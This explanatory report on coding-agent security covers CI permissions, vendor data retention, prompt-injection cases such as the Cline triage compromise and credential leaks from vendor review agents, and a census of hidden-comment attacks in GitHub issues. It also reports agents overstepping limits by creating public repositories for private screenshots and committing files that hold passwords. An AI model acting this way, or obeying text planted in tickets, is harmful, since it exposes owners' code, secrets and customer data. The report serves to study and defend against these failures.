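Agents in CI usually have a workflow token, which GitHub creates for the run. The workflow file can list the token's permissions, and GitHub then denies any that aren't listed. If the file has no list, the repository's default permissions apply.

An app is a separate identity that the owner of a repository or organisation installs. Anthropic's review workflow uses one, so the agent can post comments even though the workflow's token can only read pull requests. The workflow file has a line that lets the workflow prove its identity to the Claude GitHub App, but it does not list the app's permissions.

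Anthropic's GitHub app can read and write code, issues, pull requests, discussions, check results and workflow files. It can also rerun workflows and change repository hooks, the settings that make GitHub notify other services of events. Claude's GitHub Action uses only the permissions for code, issues and pull requests, but all of Anthropic's GitHub features share one app, and an owner cannot accept only some of its permissions. A company can create its own app with just those three permissions, but Anthropic's hosted code review and automatic fixes work only with the official app.

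Developers sometimes object to such terms. In *Turning on AI code review assistant's in OVN-Kubernetes project*, a mailing-list discussion for the open-source networking project, one participant described CodeRabbit's mandatory write access as "very intrusive". He asked what would stop the app from pushing any code to any branch, or from editing other people's comments. CodeRabbit now states that an installation used only for reviews never exercises its permission to edit workflow files. That may well be the company's practice, but GitHub does not enforce it, so someone who took over the app could use all of its permissions.

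Vendors can avoid the problem by offering more than one app. OX Security, which scans code for weaknesses, has a read-only app for customers who want to fix the code themselves and another that can open pull requests.

An agent on a developer's own machine usually works with her login, so it doesn't need an app or a workflow token. If she can read forty repositories and restart the shop's server, the agent may be able to do the same.

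Connectors link an agent to another service, such as Jira or Slack. They often act with the rights of the person who authorised them. If a manager connects Jira so that an agent can sort bug reports, the agent may also be able to read personnel complaints in another project she has access to.

Finally, workflows often pass secrets, including the model key, to programs as environment variables, which are named values that a program can look up while it runs. The harness needs the key to call the model, but the model never needs to see it. In April 2026, Microsoft found that the agent in Claude's GitHub Action could obtain the model key and possibly other credentials, because the tool for running commands worked in a sandbox without the keys but the tool for reading files did not. Anthropic fixed this within a week.

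Anthropic also lets a workflow exchange a proof of identity from GitHub for access to Claude, so the repository doesn't have to store a long-lived key that someone could copy. This takes more work to set up than pasting in a key.

### Access that nobody meant to grant

Agents get much of their excess access from arrangements that teams made for other reasons. Suppose the lamp shop adds a test-writing agent to a workflow that already builds and releases the website. The workflow sets the release key as an environment variable for the whole job because several steps once needed it, so the agent's step receives the key too. If the job runs on the company's own machine and the machine isn't wiped between jobs, the agent may also find files left by earlier jobs.

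Sharing a model key creates a similar problem. For a company with many repositories, Anthropic suggests storing one key for the whole organisation rather than a copy in each repository. Microsoft's researchers recommend a separate key for each environment and workflow. A shared key is easier to replace on schedule, but if it leaks from the least protected repository, the company has to replace it everywhere, and the usage records may not show which workflow leaked it.

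Caches can connect workflows that otherwise have separate permissions. Many CI workflows save downloaded packages in a cache so that later runs start faster. If an agent's workflow can alter a cache that the release workflow uses, the agent may influence what the company releases without having access to the release key. The attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent, used a shared cache in this way.

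Installing an app across an organisation extends its permissions to repositories where nobody uses it. CodeRabbit can be installed on selected repositories or on all of them, and "all" includes any that the organisation creates later. An owner who chooses "all" to try the app on one project also gives it access to a payroll system whose repository is created the following year.

A monorepo, a single large repository that holds the code of many projects, has the same effect without any app. Plumb (2026) points out in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that GitHub's permissions apply to the whole repository. An agent that documents one folder can therefore read all the others. A company can require a folder's owners to approve changes to it, but this does not limit who can read it. Splitting the repository would create a real access boundary, but would make it harder for both people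 and agents to follow how the projects fit together.

### The entry to OpenAI's repository

In summer 2026, three researchers at the security start-up Hacktron showed that one connected account can give attackers access to a company's internal code. With help from Claude models, they broke into OpenAI's public help forum, where people could sign in with their OpenAI accounts. According to Plumb, a misconfiguration in OpenAI's login system then let them take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had used the forum. One of these people was an OpenAI employee who had connected Codex to the company's GitHub organisation. The researchers used that connection to open a harmless pull request in OpenAI's internal monorepo, less than 72 hours after they started.

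The researchers stopped there and did not read the source code. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the repository contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the researchers reported it. It later paid them $6,500, according to The Hacker News (2026).

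Nobody tricked Codex, and it followed the instructions of what appeared to be its user, so the case is not evidence that it behaved badly. A thief with the employee's GitHub password might have reached the same code. However, the connection meant that a flaw in a discussion forum could expose the company's main repository, and few people would think to protect those two systems together. The researchers added that employees could also connect Slack and email, so "the scope of what we could theoretically access was huge".

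Requiring a person to approve every change would have offered little protection here. It could have kept the pull request out of the product, but a real attacker could have copied the code without proposing a change.

### What an agent can reveal by reading

Source code can show how a company detects fraud or where its programs are weak. Tickets may be even more sensitive, because they can contain customers' names and addresses or describe unfixed security flaws. Some repositories also contain passwords that developers left there by accident.

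An agent that reads private material and writes in a public place can disclose that material without changing any code. For example, if a customer asks on a public issue page why her payment failed, an agent might answer by quoting the private payment code. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* describes a safeguard for a related case in GitHub Agentic Workflows. When a team gives an agent in a public repository a custom token for GitHub's tools, the system automatically applies a restriction meant to prevent the agent from using the token to access private repositories. It also applies the restriction if it cannot determine whether the repository is public.

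The restriction is off by default with the standard workflow token. That token normally covers only the repository where the workflow runs, so it doesn't give access to the company's other private code.

### What vendors receive and keep

Whatever an agent reads becomes part of the prompt, which usually goes to the company that runs the model. This applies even to agents described as "running locally", because the term refers only to where their commands run. A company that uses a review service may be sharing its code with both the service and the model provider behind it.

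Anthropic's *Data usage* states that a cloud session copies the whole repository, not just the files the agent opens, to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. The user's GitHub credentials stay outside that machine, and Claude does not access connected repositories in which nobody has started a session.

Whether Anthropic trains on the data and how long it keeps it depend largely on the type of account. Under commercial terms, Anthropic does not train its models on code or prompts from Claude Code unless the customer agrees, and it normally keeps them for 30 days. On consumer plans, it keeps them for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. Claude Code also saves transcripts in plain text on the developer's machine, by default for 30 days, so someone who steals the laptop might find extracts from a repository that the developer has already deleted.

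Some companies have a zero-retention agreement, under which Anthropic does not store prompts or answers after returning the answer. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists several exceptions. For instance, the agreement does not cover other companies' integrations or data that passes through Anthropic's own feature for connecting Claude to outside tools. Anthropic may also keep content for up to two years if its safety systems flag it. Customers can still use features that the agreement does not cover, so a team can lose part of its protection by adding a connector.

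The most capable models have stricter data retention terms. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days by default, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exception for eligible customers using the Fable models while the company introduces a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. A team that upgrades its review agent to find more bugs may therefore have to accept longer data storage.

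GitHub also treats personal and company accounts differently. Since 24 April 2026 it has used data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans to train models unless the user opts out. It excludes the Business and Enterprise plans, as well as repositories that an enterprise owns. GitHub does not train on private code "at rest" (stored on its servers), but it can train on the snippets that Copilot processes while a developer works on that code. An employee who uses a personal plan for company work may therefore share code on terms that the company never chose. In response, Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows staff to use a personal plan for the university's code only if they switch training off and get written approval in advance.

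The company that runs the issue tracker may also use ticket text to improve its own AI. Atlassian changed its terms on 17 August 2026, as it announced in *Data practices built for responsible AI*. UC Today reports that the data may include the descriptions of Jira issues, and that the default settings depend on the customer's plan. Customers below the Enterprise level cannot opt out of the collection of metadata (de-identified signals about how teams work). These terms apply whether or not a company has a coding agent, so a review of the agent alone would miss them.

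If a firm already stores its code on GitHub, using a commercial account with a model provider means one more company holds parts of that code for about a month. Many firms will find this acceptable. Personal accounts are a greater concern because the firm may not know which terms apply to them. Customers' details in tickets are also a greater concern because the firm may have promised its customers not to share them.

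### What public workflows declare

Ogenrwot and colleagues read workflow files in public repositories to see which safeguards teams write into them. Among workflows that an issue or comment can start, 85% restrict who can trigger them and 19% declare the token's permissions, which suggests that teams pay more attention to who starts an agent than to what it can do afterwards. In the same group, 24% of the vendors' ready-made steps, called actions, point to a fixed version. The researchers did not observe the workflows running.

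The true share of workflows that restrict who can start them may be higher than 85%, because Claude's action checks by default whether the person who triggered it has write access, even if the workflow file doesn't require this. Ogenrwot and colleagues found the opposite pattern among workflows that run on a schedule or that someone starts by hand, which makes sense because a stranger cannot normally start these.

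The 24% figure concerns a different danger. A workflow can refer to an action by a label such as "v1", which the vendor can move to newer code, or by a fingerprint of one exact version. Someone who takes over the vendor's repository can move the label and so change what runs in every workflow that uses it, with that workflow's permissions and secrets. Anthropic's examples use the label, which may help explain why so few teams use the fingerprint. But a workflow that uses a fingerprint does not receive repairs automatically, so a team that had tied its workflow to an older version of Claude's action might have kept the file-reading flaw until someone updated the workflow.

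Ogenrwot and colleagues also examined 327 workflows that use a riskier trigger, `pull_request_target`, and found that only 55% restrict who can start them, leaving about 147 without a declared restriction. Outsiders usually propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the repository. In public repositories, GitHub normally withholds secrets from workflows started by a pull request from a fork, but with this trigger the secrets may be available.

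A review agent needs a model key, so under the normal rule it cannot review pull requests from outsiders, which are often the ones maintainers know least about. The riskier trigger allows these reviews, which is an understandable reason to use it, but it does so by bringing the key, and possibly other secrets, into a run that processes a stranger's code.

GitHub Agentic Workflows is harder to judge from its instruction files because it applies network limits by default. A workflow may still be protected even if its file sets no network rules. Of 1,120 instruction files, 50.8% declare their own network rules and only 2.7% mention a sandbox.

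### A lamp shop with a public library

Suppose the lamp shop has three private repositories, for its website, payment system and warehouse software. It also publishes a small library that other shops use to calculate delivery dates. In January it starts a pilot for each of the four tasks, and each time someone chooses the quickest way to get the agent working.

The owner of the GitHub organisation installs a review app for the website and selects "all repositories" to avoid repeating the process later. A developer wants the agent working on the library's public tickets to recognise complaints that staff have already recorded privately, so she gives it a token from her own account. Another developer adds a test-writing agent to the payment system's existing CI job. A third uses his personal subscription to draft the warehouse documentation on his laptop.

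| Task | Access needed | Actual access | Cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing website changes | Read the website's code, write comments | Write to code and workflow files in all four repositories | The app's fixed permissions and the "all repositories" option |
| Sorting the library's tickets | Read and label the library's issues | Read and change all four repositories | A token from a developer's account |
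| Testing the payment system | Read and run its code, propose tests | The same, plus keys to the cloud account and the release system | Environment variables set for the whole job |
| Documenting the warehouse software | Read its code, propose pages | Everything the developer can open, with a vendor that may train on what the agent reads | His own login and a personal plan |

The ticket agent should worry the shop most, even though it has the smallest task. Anyone can write the tickets it reads, it can see the payment code, and anyone can read its comments. The review app has broad write access too, but in private repositories it mostly reads text written by employees, so a stranger would find it harder to influence.

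The shop could remove most of the excess without making the agents less useful. It could limit the app to the website, run the test-writing agent in a separate job without the keys, and pay for a company plan. But replacing the developer's token with the standard workflow token would prevent the agent from comparing public complaints with private tickets. An employee would have to do that, perhaps for the few complaints where it matters.

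### How access grows after a pilot

An agent's permissions can grow during a pilot even if the team never changes its task. In May 2026, CodeRabbit's installation guide, *GitHub*, listed write access to code, commit statuses, issues and pull requests. By November, the list also included write access to workflow files and checks. CodeRabbit uses the workflow access when someone asks an agent to repair a failing CI job, but the new list also applies to customers who only want reviews.

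When an installed app requests a new permission, GitHub asks the owner to approve it and keeps the old permissions in place until she does. The company can refuse, but by then its developers may depend on the tool, and the request arrives among other notifications, long after anyone carefully reviewed the original list. Anthropic notes that its app may request a permission before the feature that uses it exists, which makes the request harder to assess.

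An agent's access can also grow because it does its first task well. A team that likes its review comments may ask it to make the corrections too, and the workflow's token then needs write access to the code. If the organisation chose "all repositories", the app can also reach every new repository. In the lamp shop, the review app could reach a new repository for staff salaries on the day someone created it.

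Erik Avakian, a security adviser whom Plumb interviewed, recommends that companies check an agent's credential before the agent itself, to find out whose identity the credential represents, which repositories it can read or change, and whether it can reach secrets or other services. He also advises giving agents their own accounts, so an agent does not gain new rights whenever an employee is promoted.

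Access can also outlast the agent. Many teams delete their agent workflows within a year, but deleting the workflow file only stops the runs. According to Anthropic's instructions, a team that removes Claude's action must separately delete the stored secret and uninstall the app if no other feature uses it. Even then, the key from that secret remains valid until someone cancels it in Anthropic's console.

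## How can a stranger's text turn a limited agent against its owner?

A stranger who wants the lamp shop's payment code can open a ticket on the shop's public library with text that leads the ticket agent to look up the code and quote it in a public reply. The agent would be using permissions the shop gave it, so the stranger wouldn't have to break into anything and the shop's systems would record nothing unusual.

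### Why a model can't separate its task from a ticket

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. When the shop's website saves a customer's address, it can send the command and the address to the database separately, and the database won't execute the address whatever the customer typed. A language model has no equivalent, because the developer's instructions and the ticket reach it together in one prompt. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) states that the model has no reliable mechanism for telling instructions from data. Vendors can train a model to distrust text that developers have labelled as a ticket, but this only makes injection less likely to work.

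Better labelling would not fully solve the problem, because tickets are full of legitimate requests. A customer may ask the shop to pass her complaint to whoever handles refunds, and a good triage agent should do that. A user may ask for a new feature, and a coding agent is meant to build it. Nakibly and Babo found a small game on the chat service Discord whose owner has an agent build the features that players ask for. One request contained a hidden addition that would have given the player a million points. This relied only on the agent treating a player's request as a specification, and required no technical flaw. To reject the addition, the agent would have had to know what a player is entitled to ask for.

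An agent that read only trusted people's text would be safer, but it couldn't do these jobs in a public project, where outsiders open issues and write the titles, descriptions and code of pull requests. A private company is less exposed, though a support ticket copied from a customer's email also contains a stranger's text.

The person in charge may also see less than the agent does. GitHub tickets can include comments that don't appear on the displayed page, and many projects use them for guidance in their ticket templates. Most agents receive the raw text, including hidden comments. A maintainer can therefore read a ticket carefully, see only an ordinary bug report, and assign it to an agent that also receives hidden instructions.

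Microsoft's researchers saw injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. One occurred in a copy of a large documentation project, where an agent could search files and open pull requests without supervision. A stranger's issue led the agent to propose a change that, if merged, would have stolen the login sessions of visitors to the documentation site. The researchers believe the issue's author was using the copy to test which attacks work.

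### The Agents Rule of Two

If a team can't reliably prevent injection, it can still limit the consequences. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state (alter something outside its own session, such as a file or a label) or communicate externally.

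The rule works because the worst attacks need all three properties. The attacker's text has to reach the agent, and the agent has to be able to reach something valuable and then send it out or act on it. Meta based the rule on a similar one for the Chromium browser and on Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta". If a task requires all three properties, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to validate what it does. An agent can also switch between pairs of properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

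The lamp shop's ticket agent has all three properties, and the shop can remove any one of them. It could let the agent read only employees' tickets, but the agent's purpose is to sort public complaints. It could have an employee check each reply before it appears, which would take time every day. Or it could remove the agent's access to the private repositories, which is probably the least disruptive option because few complaints require that access.

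Meta says the rule supplements least privilege. The rule does not prevent an agent's own mistakes or less serious results of injection, such as a false statement in a reply. A person may also approve an action without reading it.

It can also be hard to tell which properties an agent has. Almost every agent in CI runs near a model key. If a triage agent that reads strangers' tickets and posts comments can get at that key, it has all three properties, even if the team thinks it has no sensitive access. Other routes to sensitive systems may not appear in the agent's workflow file, as the maintainers of Cline discovered.

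### How Cline's triage agent exposed its releases

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude analysed every new GitHub issue and wrote a first response.

Cline had restricted its workflow's token, which many teams neglect to do. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the token could only read the code and write to issues. But the maintainers had also allowed any GitHub user to start the agent and had given it a shell, so it could run any command on the runner. Cline later called this combination "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

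The runner was a temporary machine, and the only secret the workflow gave it directly was the model key. The greater danger was the package cache, which GitHub lets workflows on a repository's main branch share even if they don't declare a use for it. Anyone who controlled the triage agent could put altered packages there, and Cline's nightly release job would run them on a machine that held the publishing secrets.

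The secrets for publishing Cline's nightly test versions could also be used to publish full releases. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that marketplaces for editor extensions issue tokens to a publisher, not for a single extension. Cline's command-line program used the same package for both kinds of release, so one token covered both.

Khan, a security researcher, found the weakness in late December. He tested the first step on a copy of the repository, using his own model key, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted instructions in every attempt. He reported the problem on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He followed up on 8 and 18 January and 7 February without a useful reply, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials.

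One replacement failed because Cline's staff deleted the wrong token. They had meant to revoke the one for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. They then checked a management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. On 10 February, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have working credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all the earlier tokens.

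At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program was identical to the previous version, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. StepSecurity, a company that monitors new packages, flagged the release within 14 minutes. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) explains that someone had published it by hand, without the signed record that links a package to its source code. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and revoked the right token. By then, the altered version had been downloaded about 4,000 times in about eight hours.

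The harm seems to have been small. Cline found no sign that anyone had accessed users' data, and its editor extensions were unaffected. Likhith considered OpenClaw a dangerous addition because it can run permanently in the background with broad access to a machine. But Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), rated the impact as low because the installation did not start that background service. However, the attacker could have used the same token to publish an update that stole passwords and keys from every machine that installed it.

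Human approval did not stop the attacker. Cline had told Khan that maintainers had to approve production releases, but anyone with a publishing token can publish directly to npm without that approval. The attacker also did not change Cline's source code, so there was no pull request for a reviewer to reject.

Nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker got the token, as SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes. Cline says only that an attacker could have gone through the cache, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) says that an unknown actor "reportedly" did so. The Hacker News states more firmly that this happened. The best evidence comes from the logs of Cline's nightly release job, which failed in an unusual way several times between 31 January and 3 February. Khan recognised the pattern from his own published tool for testing caches. The failures suggest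 that someone had tampered with the cache before he disclosed the problem, but they don't show how that person got in. Khan calls the triage agent the most obvious path but doesn't claim to have proved it. The attacker's identity and motive are also unknown.

Cline has since removed its AI triage workflows and says that any future ones will be read-only and have no shell access. It also stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials. The cache risk is harder for other teams to spot, because nobody had listed the cache among the agent's permissions. A team that applies the Rule of Two has to check which other jobs will later run or rely on files the agent leaves behind.

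### Fixes that leave the combination in place

Vendors' own review and coding agents have had similar weaknesses. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed an attack developed with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. Text in an issue, a comment or a pull request title could make each agent reveal credentials. The agents had powerful tools in the same environment as the credentials, and they could publish what they found through GitHub. The attacks on Anthropic's and Google's agents started automatically. For Copilot, a person first had to assign the issue to the agent, but GitHub did not display the part of the issue that contained the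 planted instructions.

Anthropic classed the flaw as critical and barred its agent from using one tool. Google added warnings to its agent's standing instructions. GitHub described the problem as a known architectural limitation. Guan objected that Google's agent still had the same tools, and said Anthropic should have allowed only the tools a security review needs. He thought the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different text, but he had not fully tested this after the fix.

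Customers may not have heard about the flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three vendors published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier that scanning tools use to recognise a known flaw. A team that had tied its workflow to an older version would therefore have had no automatic warning that the version was vulnerable. Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025, about six months before he published it.

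The file-reading flaw in Claude's GitHub Action, which Microsoft described in June 2026, shows how several protections can fail together. Claude often refuses to reveal text it recognises as a key, and GitHub automatically hides known types of key, but the researchers' test got past both. It also worked despite the extra isolation that the action applies when outsiders can start the agent. Anthropic's fix stops the file-reading tool from opening the system files that contained the key. This is more dependable than a warning in the prompt because it works even if the model has been deceived. But it protects only those files, and Microsoft also advises teams to apply the Rule of Two.

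The problem extends beyond GitHub's CI workflows. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for managing code and tickets, could lead an agent to access sensitive data with a developer's permissions. *GitLost* (Levi, 2026) describes how a public issue could cause GitHub Agentic Workflows to leak private data, even though it isolates its agents by design.

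### What people hide in GitHub issues

Security researchers choose a promising target and adjust their text until it works, so their demonstrations can't show how often real attacks happen. Nakibly and Babo looked for real attacks in 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. About 95 million of these were all the public issues and pull requests opened on GitHub between June and September 2026. The rest came from a partial archive that goes back to August 2025.

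The researchers searched for text that GitHub does not display but that an agent would receive. Two language models screened the results for text aimed at AI, and a program removed anything copied from a project's own templates. The researchers then checked the remaining 5,251 items by hand. The models had labelled 1,019 of these as attacks, but the researchers found that only 32 of them were, along with another 11 attacks among items with a different label.

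2,281 items contained hidden text meant for an AI agent. Two thirds were messages from projects to their own agents. Others set the language of an AI reviewer's comments or told contributors' agents to leave part of a form for a person to fill in. Only 43 were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items.

Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted an agent that the project itself ran, and 17 of those targeted a triage agent. Eleven of the other attacks came from a single account, which posted the same text in eleven of its own repositories, asking any visiting agent to promote its work. Excluding those, three quarters of the remaining 32 attacks targeted the projects' own agents. In nine cases the text named the agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attacker had probably read the workflow file, which is public in an open-source project.

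The most common aim, in 19 attacks, was to steal secrets. At least some of the attackers may have been researchers looking for a reward, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove a flaw is real. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks because the services can receive real secrets.

Most of the hidden text remained available for months. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. Closing an issue doesn't remove its text, so an agent that searches old issues for duplicates could still find it.

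The census did not show whether any of these attacks had succeeded. To estimate whether they could, Nakibly and Babo tested each attack on five models acting as the targeted agent, with imitation tools that recorded requests without carrying them out. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed all or part of the planted instructions in eight cases, or 19%. The other four models followed none, and neither did Luna when the researchers removed the hidden comments first.

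The result for the stronger models is encouraging but limited. Each model answered each attack only once, and zero successes in 43 attempts would be unsurprising even if the true success rate were 5%. Some attacks also failed because the Claude models returned nothing, which happened in 22 of the 43 cases for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. An empty response blocks the attack but leaves the ticket unsorted. If an agent sorts a whole day's tickets in one scheduled run, a single planted ticket might stop it from processing any of them.

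Seven of Luna's eight failures were in triage, and they matter because a team may well choose a small model for triage, where the agent runs on every new ticket. Luna followed the planted instructions in four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets, but in four of the eight attempts to make an agent give a false verdict, such as a wrong label.

A false verdict can do harm even if the agent has no access to secrets. Meta expects injection to have no meaningful impact on an agent without sensitive access, but this assumes that no other program relies on what the agent reports. In one of Microsoft's projects, a triage agent is meant to keep out untrusted text by deciding whether an issue may pass a check. The attack tried to make the agent report that the issue was acceptable, which would have let the untrusted text through.

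### Approval messages that anyone could copy

Some projects' own hidden messages create similar dependencies. Their agents use comments on an issue as a shared notepad, for instance to claim a task so that no other agent starts on it. Nakibly and Babo found 1,519 such messages in 178 projects. The rate of these messages among new issues and pull requests rose about fivefold between June and September 2026.

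In ten projects, the researchers found 47 messages recording an approval, a change ready to merge or a skipped check. Suppose the lamp shop's review agent leaves a hidden note on each pull request it approves for the shop's public code library, and a script merges any pull request with such a note. A contributor who has seen the format could add the note to his own pull request. If the script doesn't check who wrote the note, it will merge his code without a review by a person or an agent.

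Nakibly and Babo did not check whether the ten projects verify the author of a message, and they found no attack that copied a project's real format, so the risk is unproven. As a simple precaution, a program should accept an approval only from a trusted account, or rely on a label or check result that only maintainers can set. Removing all hidden comments would also stop the forgeries, but it would disable the projects' own messages. The researchers recommend removing only the hidden comments that outsiders write.

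### How much does a rare attack matter?

At the average rate in the census, a project that receives 1,000 issues, pull requests and comments a month would see one attack about every 275 years. But attackers do not choose projects at random. The repository for Google's Gemini CLI received four of the 43 attacks within six months, and repositories belonging to six large technology companies received 19 in total. A small library run by a lamp shop is a much less likely target, and the shop's private repositories are less likely still.

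The census undercounts attacks because it counted only hidden text. It excluded instructions in visible titles, which Khan used in his test of Cline's workflow and Guan used against Anthropic's reviewer. It also excluded commit messages, code and instruction files.

The rate could also rise quickly. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes at least 83 malicious posts to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. The posts targeted ordinary workflows that paste a ticket's text straight into a command, and researchers found evidence that the commands ran in two cases. This one campaign against conventional software produced nearly twice as many malicious posts as the census found against agents in more than a year. Attackers may be neglecting agents because easier targets exist. Developers can fix these workflows by keeping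 the ticket's text out of the command, but they have no equally reliable fix for a model that has to read the ticket.

The success rates are just as uncertain. Most of the models in the census resisted attacks that strangers had written in advance and posted once. The Next Web cites an analysis of 78 studies in which attackers who adapted their text to the agent's defences succeeded more than 85% of the time. Many of the models in those studies are older than the ones in the census, but the difference in method probably matters too. Someone who wants a particular company's code can keep trying, since each attempt requires only filing another ticket.

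For most teams, what the agent can reach is therefore a better measure of risk than how often attacks occur. If the lamp shop's ticket agent can only add labels to public issues and no other program acts on those labels, an employee loses a few minutes to a successful attack. If the agent still has the developer's token, the same ticket could expose the payment code. The shop loses little by withdrawing the token, so the rarity of attacks is a poor reason to keep it. The decision is harder when the access helps the agent do its job, as a shell helps a triage agent reproduce bugs. A small project could reasonably accept that risk if the agent can't reach any valuable secrets, but a project that publishes software to millions of people could not.

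## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

The best-documented accidents with coding agents in 2026 are leaks. A developer asks for something ordinary, and private material ends up somewhere she did not expect, often without a code change that a reviewer could reject. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, points out that US bodies such as the standards institute NIST already define an insider threat by a person's access, not their intent. By that definition, an agent with an employee's access is an insider too. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, and most of the evidence on such accidents comes from companies with a similar commercial interest.

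### Screenshots in public repositories

When a developer changes how a page looks, reviewers want before-and-after screenshots. On GitHub, she can drag them into the pull request in her browser. An agent on her laptop usually works through GitHub's command-line program, which could add text to a pull request but not attach images, as Heaton (2026) explains in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*. According to Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, many agents got around this by putting the screenshots in a public repository, where anyone could see them.

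Glow, which sells security for AI on employees' computers, found more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to verify a fix to a billing screen. The agent published screenshots showing a utility company's billing records, and the screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer.

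The agents could do this because they worked with the developers' own GitHub logins, which allow a user to create public repositories. In 93% of the cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's personal username, so a company that searched only its own GitHub organisation would have missed them. Programs that scan for leaked secrets usually miss them too, because they read only text. A rule that a person must approve every merge does not apply to a new repository in someone's personal account.

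Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, using Opus 5, on a private copy of the game Minesweeper. The agent explained that GitHub could not display pictures from a private repository in the pull request's description, and that the repository was supposed to contain only the game's single page. This requirement ruled out the simplest alternative, storing the pictures next to the code. The agent concluded that it had to host them elsewhere, "so I created a new public repo". It could have left them on the laptop and told the developer where to find them. The test shows that an agent may publish private images without any attacker, but one run cannot show how often this happens.

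At one software vendor, agents began publishing screenshots in early July, and within a week more than a dozen had saved the method as a skill, a set of instructions an agent can reuse. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features that were months from release. Elsewhere, the workaround came from gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Developers at about a third of the affected organisations were running it. In several large organisations the agent had found the tool itself, but in others the developer may have chosen it, so agents may not be responsible for all 13,000 images.

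Pipeline Mag's *PixelLeak* (2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, notes that all the figures come from one vendor. They count leaked images, not requests for screenshots, so they do not give a failure rate. The article also reports that GitHub's command-line program can now attach pictures. This removes the original reason for the workaround, but an agent with the old skill may keep using the workaround until someone deletes the skill file. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Glow recommends that security teams, not individual developers, control agents' settings.

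### Passwords in saved approvals

The second large leak came from a safety feature. When Claude Code asks to run a command, the developer can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, the program then saves this approval to a settings file in the project folder. An approval can cover a pattern, such as any command that runs the tests, or one exact command. If an exact command contains a password, the file will contain it too, in plain text.

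Suppose a developer at the lamp shop asks an agent to look up an order in the test database. The agent proposes a command that includes the database password, and she approves it permanently to avoid being asked again. This saves the command, including the password, in a file in the project folder. If she or the agent later commits the whole folder to the shop's public code library, anyone can read the password.

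Claude Code tries to prevent this by telling Git, the program that records changes to the code, to ignore the file on that computer. But this setting is not copied with the project, and it has no effect on a file that someone has already committed. *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports on a study in which Apiiro, a software security company, traced the file's history in 1,105 repositories. In 539 of them, a commit that listed Claude as a co-author had changed the file. Apiiro concludes that Claude often commits the file itself.

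Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the file on public GitHub, and 1,122 of them (1.1%) contained at least one secret. Its headline figure of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories also includes earlier versions of the file, settings files that teams share on purpose, and saved transcripts of agents' sessions (Cornelißen, 2026, *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*). Current copies of the file held 1,379 different secrets, and earlier versions held another 734. A developer who deletes the file therefore still has to replace every password and key it ever contained.

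A value counted as a secret if it either matched a known key format or was a password or token next to a public server's address, and if an AI reviewer agreed that it was a secret. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets worked. One company confirmed that its key had been live, but some of the others may have expired. The criteria probably also missed some working passwords, such as those for servers on private networks.

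According to Cornelißen, about one in ten files over 8 kilobytes contained secrets, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. The file grows with each permanent approval, so a team that checked it after a two-week pilot might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the problem did not affect them.

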